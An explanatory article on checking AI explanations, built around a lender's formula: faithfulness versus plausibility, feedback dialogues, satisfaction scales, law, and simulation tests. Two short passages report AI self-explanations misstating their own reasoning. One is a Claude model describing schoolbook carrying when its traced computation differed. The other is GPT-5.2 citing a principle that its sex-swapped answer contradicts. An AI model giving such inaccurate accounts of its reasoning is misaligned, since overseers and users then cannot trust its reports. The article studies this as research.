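# Checking explanations of AI models with user feedback and domain experts

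## What there is to check in an explanation

An explanation of an AI model describes, in words, numbers or pictures, why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. A loan applicant may want one from the lender that turned her down, and a doctor may want one before acting on a program's diagnosis. The field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI, and it has many more methods for making them than agreed ways to judge them. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) surveyed the field for medicine in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*. They found no quantitative measure for some of the qualities they wanted in an explanation, such as clarity, and concluded that explanations had not yet been shown to be beneficial in practice.

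For most purposes, an explanation can be checked against the model's input-output mapping, which is the rule, known or unknown, by which the model turns each possible input into an output. A model might turn a loan application into a score, for example, or an X-ray into a diagnosis. Nobody can write out the mapping of a large neural network as a readable rule, but anyone who can run the network can sample the mapping one input at a time. Language models need extra care because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A language model therefore maps a prompt to a distribution of likely answers, and a single run yields only one of them.

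### A lender with a known formula

Take a lender whose model fits on one line:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (number of missed payments) − 4 (if the address is in region R)

The lender approves any score of 5 or more. An applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and lives in region R. She scores 1, so the lender refuses her. Because the formula is known, anyone can work out whether the lender would have approved her with a different record.

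| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 8 − 3 − 4 = 1 | Refusal |
| No missed payment | 8 − 4 = 4 | Refusal |
| Address outside region R | 8 − 3 = 5 | Approval |
| No missed payment, address outside region R | 8 | Approval |
| Income of 60,000 | 12 − 3 − 4 = 5 | Approval |

Suppose she asks for the reason for the refusal and receives one of three explanations. Explanation A is that she missed a payment. Explanation B is that the address is in region R. Explanation C is the whole formula with its threshold.

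### The forms an explanation takes

Explanations A and B are single sentences, and C is the model itself, written out. Most explanations that researchers study take one of a few other forms.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For this applicant, the attribution could be +8 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −4 for the region. Many attribution methods, including the widely used SHAP, estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, over all the orders in which the features could join. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) note in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that these values have the advantage of summing to the model's actual output when added to its output for an empty input.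 The lender's score is a plain sum, so each feature adds the same amount in every order, and the three values total 1. The values depend on the starting point. If the starting point is a typical applicant with an income of 50,000 instead of a blank form, this applicant's income gets a value of −2 instead of +8.

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, used to find out what the model would have returned instead. The standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. Such a statement gives the model's output for only one other input, but readers easily infer more from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account,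 who learns that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan. She may well infer that $16,000 would also be enough, or that the advice would still hold if her salary changed slightly. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because both inferences depend on further properties of the model, which the paper calls monotonicity and stability.

A rule covers a whole class of inputs. "The lender refuses everyone in region R who has missed a payment and earns less than 60,000" is a true rule about this model.

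Some developers have a language model write up the attributions as prose, since few readers want a column of numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests this approach by giving a language model the three features with the largest SHAP values. It compares each feature's value, sign and rank in the prose with the originals, partly because earlier work had found that language models flipped signs that ran against expectation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit risk. According to the attributions, one borrower's age, income and plan to fund a venture lowered the risk, but the prose described all three as raising it. That made three of the four claims that the study could check wrong about direction. The prose also left out the size of the loan, which had the largest attribution. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that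 the prose may misdescribe the attributions, in addition to any errors the attributions make in describing the model.

A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats free-text explanations separately from chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a self-explanation can be an introspective report, because the model generates it by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process.

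### Clear, true and sound

One can check each of the lender's three replies for clarity, agreement with the model, and domain soundness. Clarity is how easily the intended reader can understand the explanation. Agreement with the model is how well the explanation's claims about which inputs lead to which outputs hold when someone runs the model. Domain soundness is whether the explanation's reasons are good by the standards of the field, which for the lender is credit.

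Explanation A is clear, because it is short and concerns something the applicant remembers, but it is false. In its ordinary sense, it implies that the same application with a clean payment record would have succeeded, but the model scores that application at 4, which is still a refusal. A single missed payment never changes the decision for someone who earns 40,000. With or without it, the lender refuses her inside region R and approves her outside it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that one can check such claims directly by changing the inputs and observing the output.

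The missed payment cost the applicant 3 points, so "the missed payment lowered your score" would be true. But she asked about the decision, and that claim doesn't explain it. If she applies again after the missed payment drops off her record, she will still be refused. A correct attribution of −3 to the missed payment could therefore lead a hasty reader to accept Explanation A. Before testing an explanation, the tester has to settle exactly which claim it makes.

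Explanation B is just as clear, and it is true, since the same application from outside region R scores 5 and passes. A credit expert may still reject the reason, because an address is weak evidence of whether a particular borrower will repay, and penalizing a district can in effect penalize whichever group mostly lives there. This is an objection to the lender's rule, which the expert can criticize only because the explanation describes it correctly.

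An experiment in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that tests of explanations can confuse these two things. Wang and Wang took a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits and whose weights faithfully explain its outputs. They then altered the weights for the top left pixel so that it became the largest contributor for every digit. This raised every digit's score by the same amount, so the model's answers did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. But the explanation's score on the Pointing Game, a popular test of whether the most important pixel falls on the object in the picture, fell from 100 per cent to 0. The explanation was still correct, and it scored badly because it revealed the model's new reliance on the corner pixel. Wang and Wang use the term "alignment metrics" for tests that compare an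 explanation with prior knowledge. They argue that such a mismatch is a fault in the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find mismatches.

The usual argument for having experts read explanations assumes that the explanations agree with the model, and it fails when they do not. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can verify whether that reasoning is sound. Markus and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to see a model's features to check whether it had used inappropriate ones. But a credit expert who reads Explanation A will find nothing wrong, because missed payments are an ordinary ground for refusal, and she will approve a model that in fact rejected the applicant because of the applicant's address. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully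 Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a convincing explanation that is untrue of the model may be the worst case. In their more serious example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the convincing explanation that comes with it.

Explanation C agrees with the model perfectly because it is the mapping, but many applicants could not use it. They would have to convert an income into tens of thousands, put their own record into the formula, compare the result with a threshold and then work backwards to find out what to change. A credit analyst could do this in a minute, so how clear C is depends on the reader. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of short texts that describe components inside language models, treats readability and accuracy separately because a description can be accurate but incomprehensible.

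Experts can also have trouble understanding a system's reasoning. The first expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, explained their decisions by paraphrasing the rules behind them. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), early attempts to deploy expert systems failed because their expert users did not understand the reasoning behind a recommendation or diagnosis.

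Explanation B is far shorter than C because it leaves out the income and the missed payment, and writers disagree about whether such an omission makes an explanation less faithful. Markus and colleagues include completeness in their definition of fidelity, so a faithful explanation must be true to the model and also contain enough information to compute the output for a given input. (They call being true to the model "soundness", which is unrelated to soundness in the field.) *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats an explanation that leaves out secondary factors as less complete but still faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. This second definition is more workable for checking explanations, because only something like Explanation C could meet the stricter one.

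An explanation can still do harm by leaving things out. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that an income of 60,000 would have secured the loan. This is clear and true, and no credit expert would dispute income as a reason, but it hides the region penalty. One remedy is to give several different counterfactuals instead of the nearest one, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests for many situations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* has domain experts and the organisation that runs the system decide which factors must always appear. A domain expert is someone trained in the field where the model is used, such as a credit analyst or a dermatologist, who may know little about machine learning.

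### The mapping and the process behind it

Many researchers want explanations to be faithful, which is a stronger property than agreement with the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the target as "the true reasoning process of the model", and two programs can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through different processes. For example, the lender might compute each score from the formula or look it up in a table that lists every combination of income, payments and region. Explanation C agrees with both programs but describes how only one of them works.

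Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case of this in a real system. Researchers traced part of the computation inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum roughly and one that calculated the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so comparing outputs would not reveal that Claude's account differs from the procedure the researchers found. However, Anthropic estimates that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts.

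Parcalabescu and Frank conclude from this gap that the tests in common use should not be called faithfulness tests. Most of these tests change an input and observe the output. In their view, this measures self-consistency, which a faithful explanation must have but an unfaithful one may have too. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends calling them faithfulness tests. If changing one input shifts the output, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context, and can check whether the explanation reflects the dependence. The paper adds that examining a model's internals can also mislead, since one method for reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity often picked up unrelated features.

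Both sides can accept that a model's outputs are enough to refute an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and it found that most of the self-explanations it studied were not seriously misleading. One exception came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a dilemma about a vehicle, the model chose to continue straight on, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women, and it gave as its principle that one should not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. These two answers are enough to show, without looking inside GPT-5.2, that the stated principle does not govern its choices. If the answers had matched, we still would not know what did govern them.

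An applicant who has been refused only needs an explanation that agrees with the model's decisions, because she wants to know which changes would lead to which decisions. The model's inner process matters more to someone who must rely on the model for untested inputs, since two processes that give the same outputs on every tested input may give different outputs on the next one.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

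Researchers recognized before current AI that an explanation can suit its reader without being true of the machine. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed fidelity separately from naturalness and sensitivity to the user's knowledge and goals. To preserve fidelity, they ruled out text written in advance by a programmer, because it would stay the same when the program changed. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to fit the user. She warned that human evaluation could favor explanations that resemble a user's mistaken picture of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg, crediting Herman among others, described the distinction using the now-common terms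 plausibility and faithfulness, and added the contested claim that people cannot judge faithfulness at all.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Explanation A is very plausible. Plausibility overlaps with clarity and domain soundness but differs from both. A reader can understand an explanation and still disbelieve it, most likely when it contradicts what she already believed. An explanation can also convince one person and fail by the standards of the field. For example, Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary impresses a lay reader, while a doctor sees its flawed reasoning.

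### People, experts and computation

Researchers usually sort evaluations of explanations by who takes part and on what task, following Doshi-Velez and Kim. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work. Credit analysts, for example, might handle live applications with and without explanations, while the lender counts how many wrong refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding comparison with explanations that human colleagues have written for the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation helps, but it is expensive.

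In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They may pick the better of two explanations, or use explanations to predict the model's output on new inputs, which is called forward simulation. The choice of task matters because a person's satisfaction (her own report that the explanation met the need behind her question) can differ from her understanding (what she can do after reading it). An applicant who has read Explanation A may be quite satisfied, but if asked what the lender would decide about a neighbour with the same income and no missed payments, she will wrongly predict an approval.

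Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal measure, such as the length of a rule or a score for how often the explanation agrees with the model. In the lender's case, a few lines of code could expose Explanation A by rerunning the formula on changed applications. The same code could not detect that Explanation C baffles the applicant or that Explanation B rests on a doubtful reason.

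In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue for testing the parts of an explanation system separately, with user studies for how it presents an explanation and mainly algorithmic checks for how it generates one. They also caution against replacing studies that use real experts, data and tasks with cheaper, simplified ones, because the results can be very different.

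## Finding out what the user needs and asking whether the explanation met it

A user can only say whether an explanation met her need if she and the lender agree on what the need was, and "why was I refused?" can express several needs. The applicant from region R may want to know what counted against her, why her neighbour got a loan, or what to do before she applies again. She may also be asking about herself more than about the lender's system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking why the system denied someone credit and asking why she is not creditworthy. An explanation of the model answers only the first question. For example, the model may rely on her address because it happens to correlate with repayment, but knowing this would not show her how to become a safer borrower.

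### Questions and the explanations that can answer them

Most questions about a single decision fall into five types, and each calls for a different kind of explanation.

| The user's question | What can answer it | The answer for the lender's applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | A feature attribution | Starting from a blank form, her income added 8 points, the missed payment took off 3 and the address took off 4 |
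| Why not the other decision? | A comparison with an approved case | A neighbour just outside region R with the same income and record scored 5 |
| What if one thing were different? | A rerun of the model with that change | Without the missed payment she would score 4, which is still a refusal |
| What can I change? | A counterfactual limited to things she can change | An income of 60,000, or 45,000 once the missed payment is off her record |
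| Can I rely on it? | Error rates on similar cases | The formula cannot supply this |

Unlike the others, the last question cannot be answered even with a complete account of the model. To answer it, the lender would have to compare its past decisions with what borrowers later repaid, but it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

Developers can do this matching in advance. In *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences* (Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga, 2022), experts list the questions each group of users is likely to ask and choose an explanation method for each question. For loan applicants, they use SHAP attributions to explain why the lender rejected the application, and counterfactuals to show what changes would get it approved. A trainee loan officer using the same system gets a different set of questions and methods.

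An explanation of the right type can still be too complex or unclear for its user. Martens and colleagues call such an explanation incoherent and give the example of a SHAP explanation sent to a lay applicant.

### Writing down what would count as success

Suppose the applicant wants to know what she can change. Before drafting an explanation, the lender could write down a pass criterion:

> After reading the explanation, the applicant can name a change she could make that would lead to approval. When the lender makes that change to her application and reruns the model, the model approves it. At least 80 per cent of the applicants who asked this question say the explanation told them what they would need to change.

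The 80 per cent figure is a choice the lender should make before seeing any results. Explanation A (the missed payment) fails because it is false, B (the address) because it is useless to someone who can't move house, and C (the formula) because few applicants could work out the answer from it. Explanation D could pass: "With your present record you would need an income of 60,000. Once the missed payment is off your record, 45,000 would be enough."

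Explanation D would have failed if she had asked why the lender refused her, because it leaves out her address. A criterion for that question could require the explanation to name every fact about her that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. Here, those facts are her income and her address.

Wijekoon and colleagues give their loan chatbot a written pass rule too. Applicants respond to three statements: that they now understand better how the system works, that the explanations had enough detail, and that the experience helps them judge when to trust the system. The explanations pass if the group responds positively to two of the three. Setting a rule in advance is useful, but this one doesn't specify how many applicants must agree with a statement for the group's response to count as positive. None of the statements covers whether applicants found out what to change, which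 is one of the two questions the chatbot is meant to answer.

The purpose of an explanation also affects which qualities a criterion should stress. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 qualities for various purposes, on a five-point scale. For auditing a model, faithfulness rated highest, with an average of 4.66. For learning what a system can do, it averaged 4.10, slightly below ease of understanding at 4.24. Openness about the explanation's limits ranked high for nearly every purpose and came second overall. These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks, and none of the purposes was to get a decision about oneself reversed.

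### When the question goes beyond the explanation

Users rarely notice those limits on their own. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an applicant whose credit score was 31 when he needed 50. Each participant saw three explanations of the score: an attribution chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed fixed. The interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions.

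Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but they also drew conclusions it didn't support. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. All nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of their curves, which do not show how much a feature contributed. A reader of Explanation D could make the same mistake and conclude that her low income counted most against her, even though a neighbour with the same income got a loan.

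More information did not reliably correct these errors. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, they often stuck with a favourite and treated the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered each follow-up question with the right type of explanation also failed to correct many misreadings, because it never told participants why the earlier explanation could not answer the question.

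The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this missing step. It handles each question in four stages:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It compares that need with a stored description of the explanation on screen, which covers the explanation's purpose, how the software generates it, and what a reader cannot conclude from it.
3. If the need goes beyond the explanation, it tells the user so and gives the reason.
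4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question, and keeps the original in view.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary code computes the explanations. This reduces the risk of invented figures, but the model can still choose the wrong tool. In a manual check of 100 questions, it chose the right tool for 83.

For the lender's applicant, this design could prevent the misreading behind Explanation A. If she sees −3 next to her missed payment and asks whether a clean record would have got her the loan, the chatbot should reply that the chart describes her current score and cannot show the effect of a change. It would then rerun the model with a clean record and report a score of 4.

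Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, who saw either attribution charts or curves. For each type, one group saw only the explanation and a brief note, a second used a chatbot that pointed out limits but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of those six that participants got right.

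| Condition | Attribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Full Navigator | 65.7 | 60.6 |

Participants' scores on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent with the attribution chart, so they had not simply learned to click "cannot tell".

Some of the gain over the explanation alone may come from the instructions. Both chatbot groups read that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and they saw sample questions about its limits. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group with only the explanation. The comparison between the two chatbots is more convincing because both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Users of the full Navigator still did better, by 16 points with the chart and 26 with the curves,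 but they wrongly answered more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

Their ratings hardly reflected these differences. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. People who had heard about the attribution chart's limits rated it as less detailed than did people who had seen the same chart without a chatbot. A lender relying on this rating alone would have chosen not to tell readers about the chart's limits.

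### Where the law fixes the need

In the European Union and the United States, the law partly determines what a lender's explanation must do. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the credit agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the agency could instead say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close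 to a counterfactual. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling thus demands both accuracy and clarity. Explanation A would fail on accuracy, and Explanation C would risk failing on clarity.

The GDPR right to an explanation has a gap where a person makes the final decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, notes that most medical AI falls outside the rule on automated decisions because a clinician formally decides, so the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. The gap is narrower in credit because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

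Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals. The article does not mention accuracy separately, but an explanation that misstated the main elements of a decision could hardly satisfy it. Ankolekar points out that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies what makes an explanation meaningful in practice.

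Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing most of the postponed duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear how much an applicant could obtain under it before December 2027. The delay does not affect the applicant's rights under the GDPR.

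In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

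The commentary also lets a lender choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Suppose those people typically lived outside region R and had missed no payments. The notice would then list her address (4 points short) and her missed payment (3 points short). Both reasons would be accurate about her score, but the second could mislead her in the same way as Explanation A. A notice can therefore comply with these rules and still fail the lender's own pass criterion.

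### A feedback dialogue

After giving the user an explanation, the lender can ask whether it met her need. A rating at the bottom of a letter gives the lender a score, but a short dialogue can also reveal what went wrong with the explanation in time to correct it.

The dialogue begins by confirming the user's question. The chatbot in Wijekoon and colleagues' 2022 paper offers a list of common questions, lets the user type her own, and checks which decision she means. The lender's version might confirm that she wants to know what would get this application approved, then give only Explanation D.

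The next step is to ask a follow-up question about that need. People can easily say yes to "was this helpful?" out of politeness, so it is more informative to ask the user whether she now knows what she would need to change, and what is still missing.

Then the lender asks her to restate the explanation in her own words, which clinicians call teach-back. Presenting this as a check on the lender's wording makes her less likely to feel examined. Ankolekar proposes judging explanations for patients by whether the patients can say afterwards what the system recommends, how confident it is, what its main limits are and what the alternatives are. If the applicant replies that she will wait for the missed payment to drop off her record and then reapply on the same income, she has misread Explanation D, even if she feels satisfied with it.

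What the lender does next depends on her reply:

- If she has misunderstood something in the explanation, the lender rewords it. Here it could say outright that a clean record alone would not be enough.
- If she has understood it but still has a question, she needs another type of explanation. The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest that the lender should also say why the earlier one could not answer her.
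- If she disputes the facts or the decision, or a second attempt fails, a member of staff should take over.

The chatbot in the 2022 paper has no restatement step and never refers the user to a person. A loan applicant who is dissatisfied with one explanation gets the other, and then the explanations end whether or not she is satisfied. The chatbot responds to disagreement mainly by recording it. In a sample conversation, a clinician objects that the system has missed a hairline fracture. The chatbot replies that the system is right 83 per cent of the time and that the feedback will help to improve it. An applicant who says that she never missed a payment needs someone who can correct her record. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR also gives her the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

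Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) model such dialogues mathematically in *Providing personalized Explanations*. They treat an explanation as a chain of reasoning from starting claims to a conclusion. The user understands it only if she has grounds for every starting claim and can follow every step. The explainer learns from her feedback which parts she lacks and uses this to choose the next explanation. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with the user justified in accepting the conclusion, as long as the explainer knows an explanation she can understand. The lender's software may not have one, in which case a person would need to finish the dialogue. In the model, anything a person has full grounds for is true, so it does not cover a user who follows every step of a false explanation.

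The lender should record how many attempts each user needed and how many dialogues went to staff. If most applicants are satisfied only after a second attempt, the first explanation needs work, even if the final ratings are high.

### Satisfaction scales

To compare explanations across many users, the lender needs to ask everyone the same questions, but researchers have not agreed on which questions to use. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies and described several competing definitions of what to measure and how. They excluded another 84 health care papers because these reported no evaluation with users.

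The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, is among the best-known questionnaires for rating explanations. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation is satisfying, is detailed enough, is useful for their goals, and helps them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hoffman's team had experts assess whether the statements were relevant and ran pilot studies to test whether the scale measures what it should and separates good explanations from bad ones.

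The Hoffman scale was designed for single explanations. The XEQ scale, short for XAI Experience Quality, covers a whole series of them, such as a conversation with a chatbot. Its developers collected 33 statements from earlier questionnaires, wrote 7 about interaction, and cut the total to 32 by merging and rewording. Thirteen experts then rated each statement for relevance and clarity, and 18 survived. They fall under four headings:

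| Heading | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Learning | "The information presented during the experience was clear." |
| Utility | "The experience helped me make more informed decisions." |
| Fulfilment | "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs." |
| Engagement | "I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner." |

The developers tested the scale on 238 people, who took the role of either a student choosing courses or a welfare applicant. Each person saw either a good series of explanations or a deliberately poor one, which had little variety and did not fit the user's questions or knowledge. The good versions averaged 71 out of 90 points and the poor ones 58. People who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.96). When 35 of the students rated the same material again four weeks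 later, their two scores correlated at 0.76.

These results show that the scale is consistent and can detect a large difference in quality between groups, but it is much less accurate for individuals. A statistical classifier that used a person's 18 answers to predict which version she had seen was right only 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The averages are also a poor absolute standard, because even explanations designed to be bad averaged 58 points, or 3.2 out of 5 per statement, which is slightly above neutral. A lender should therefore compare two versions of an explanation rather than treat any score above 3 as a pass. The four headings may add little to the total, since the developers found that a single factor explained most of the variation. They had tested the scale on only two applications and were planning studies in medicine.

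Some of the statements also favor explanations that make the system look good. Users rate whether they are confident about using it, whether the experience helped them build trust in it, and whether the information showed that it performs well. An honest explanation that revealed the region penalty could score lower on all three. Hoffman's statement about when to trust the system and when not to trust it doesn't have this problem. The lender would still have to add a question for its own pass criterion, whether the applicant learned what to change, because neither scale covers that directly.

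Refused applicants may also rate an explanation lower because they resent the refusal. To limit this effect, the lender can randomly assign refused applicants one of two versions of the explanation and compare the ratings. Even high ratings don't show what readers understood or whether the explanation is true of the model, so each needs its own test.

### What the replies can show

Suppose the lender asks 50 applicants whether the explanation told them what they would need to change, and 40 say yes. That is 80 per cent, exactly the level in the pass criterion. But another 50 applicants would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between the two values of

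(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share who said yes, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval is about 67 to 89 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate well below 80 per cent. For the whole interval to lie above 80 per cent, at least 46 of the 50 would have to say yes.

The interval also assumes that the 50 are a random sample of the applicants the lender cares about. If the lender wrote to 500 people and only these 50 replied, that assumption may be badly wrong, and the calculation would not reveal this. The true rate among the 500 could be anywhere from 8 per cent (40 out of 500), if none of the other 450 was satisfied, to 98 per cent (490 out of 500), if all of them were. The replies alone cannot narrow this range, because its width equals the share of people who did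 not reply, here 90 per cent. Collecting more replies at the same response rate would therefore not help.

A feedback dialogue can have the same problem without anyone noticing. In the chatbot from the 2022 paper, the questionnaire comes at the end, typically after users indicate they are satisfied. Users who give up halfway leave no rating, and they are probably less satisfied than those who finish. The lender should therefore report completed questionnaires as a share of all dialogues started.

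Following up with people who did not reply is usually more useful than sending another mass mailing. The lender could pick 50 of the 450 non-respondents at random and telephone them until nearly all have answered. If half of them say yes, about 225 of the 450 were probably satisfied. Adding the 40 who said yes in the first replies gives 265 out of 500, or 53 per cent, far below the 80 per cent that those replies suggested.

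## Testing what the user understood

Even if every applicant answered the lender's questionnaire, the answers would only show how well people think they understood, and people tend to overestimate their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiment, in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step accounts of how four of them work, the participants rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered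 studies with 607 people in total.

Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 107 people recruited online to act as private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's default risk, and rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average. After they explored a version with SHAP attributions, their average rating rose to 4.75. They then described the model's behaviour in writing and answered eight questions about its predictions. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings hardly changed during the test, but fell to 3.64 once they saw their results, below their initial rating.

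Another 40 people did the study on a video call with a moderator. They spent more than twice as long on the explanations but answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average. Writing the description alone lowered their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95.

### Three kinds of test

The lender could run a forward simulation as follows:

1. The user studies some past applications, with the lender's decisions and the explanations.
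2. The user sees new applications without the decisions.
3. The user predicts each decision.
4. The lender counts how many predictions match the model's output.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual prediction as a task in which the user sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. This suits a refused applicant better because she mainly wants to know about her own application. The table shows what she would probably predict from three of the explanations introduced earlier: A (she missed a payment), B (her address is in region R) and D (she would need an income of 60,000, or 45,000 once the missed payment is off her record).

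| Change to her application | Model's decision | Prediction from A | Prediction from B | Prediction from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | Refusal | Approval | Refusal | Refusal |
| Address outside region R | Approval | Refusal | Approval | None |
| Income of 60,000 | Approval | Refusal | Refusal | Approval |

A reader who relies on explanation A gets every case wrong. Explanation B is true, but a reader who assumes it is complete gets the last case wrong. Explanation D implies nothing about the address, and researchers disagree about how to score such cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calculates accuracy only on cases where the explanation implies an answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had users predict every case, because otherwise an explanation that covers very few cases could get a high score. The lender could report accuracy on the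 covered cases and the share of cases covered.

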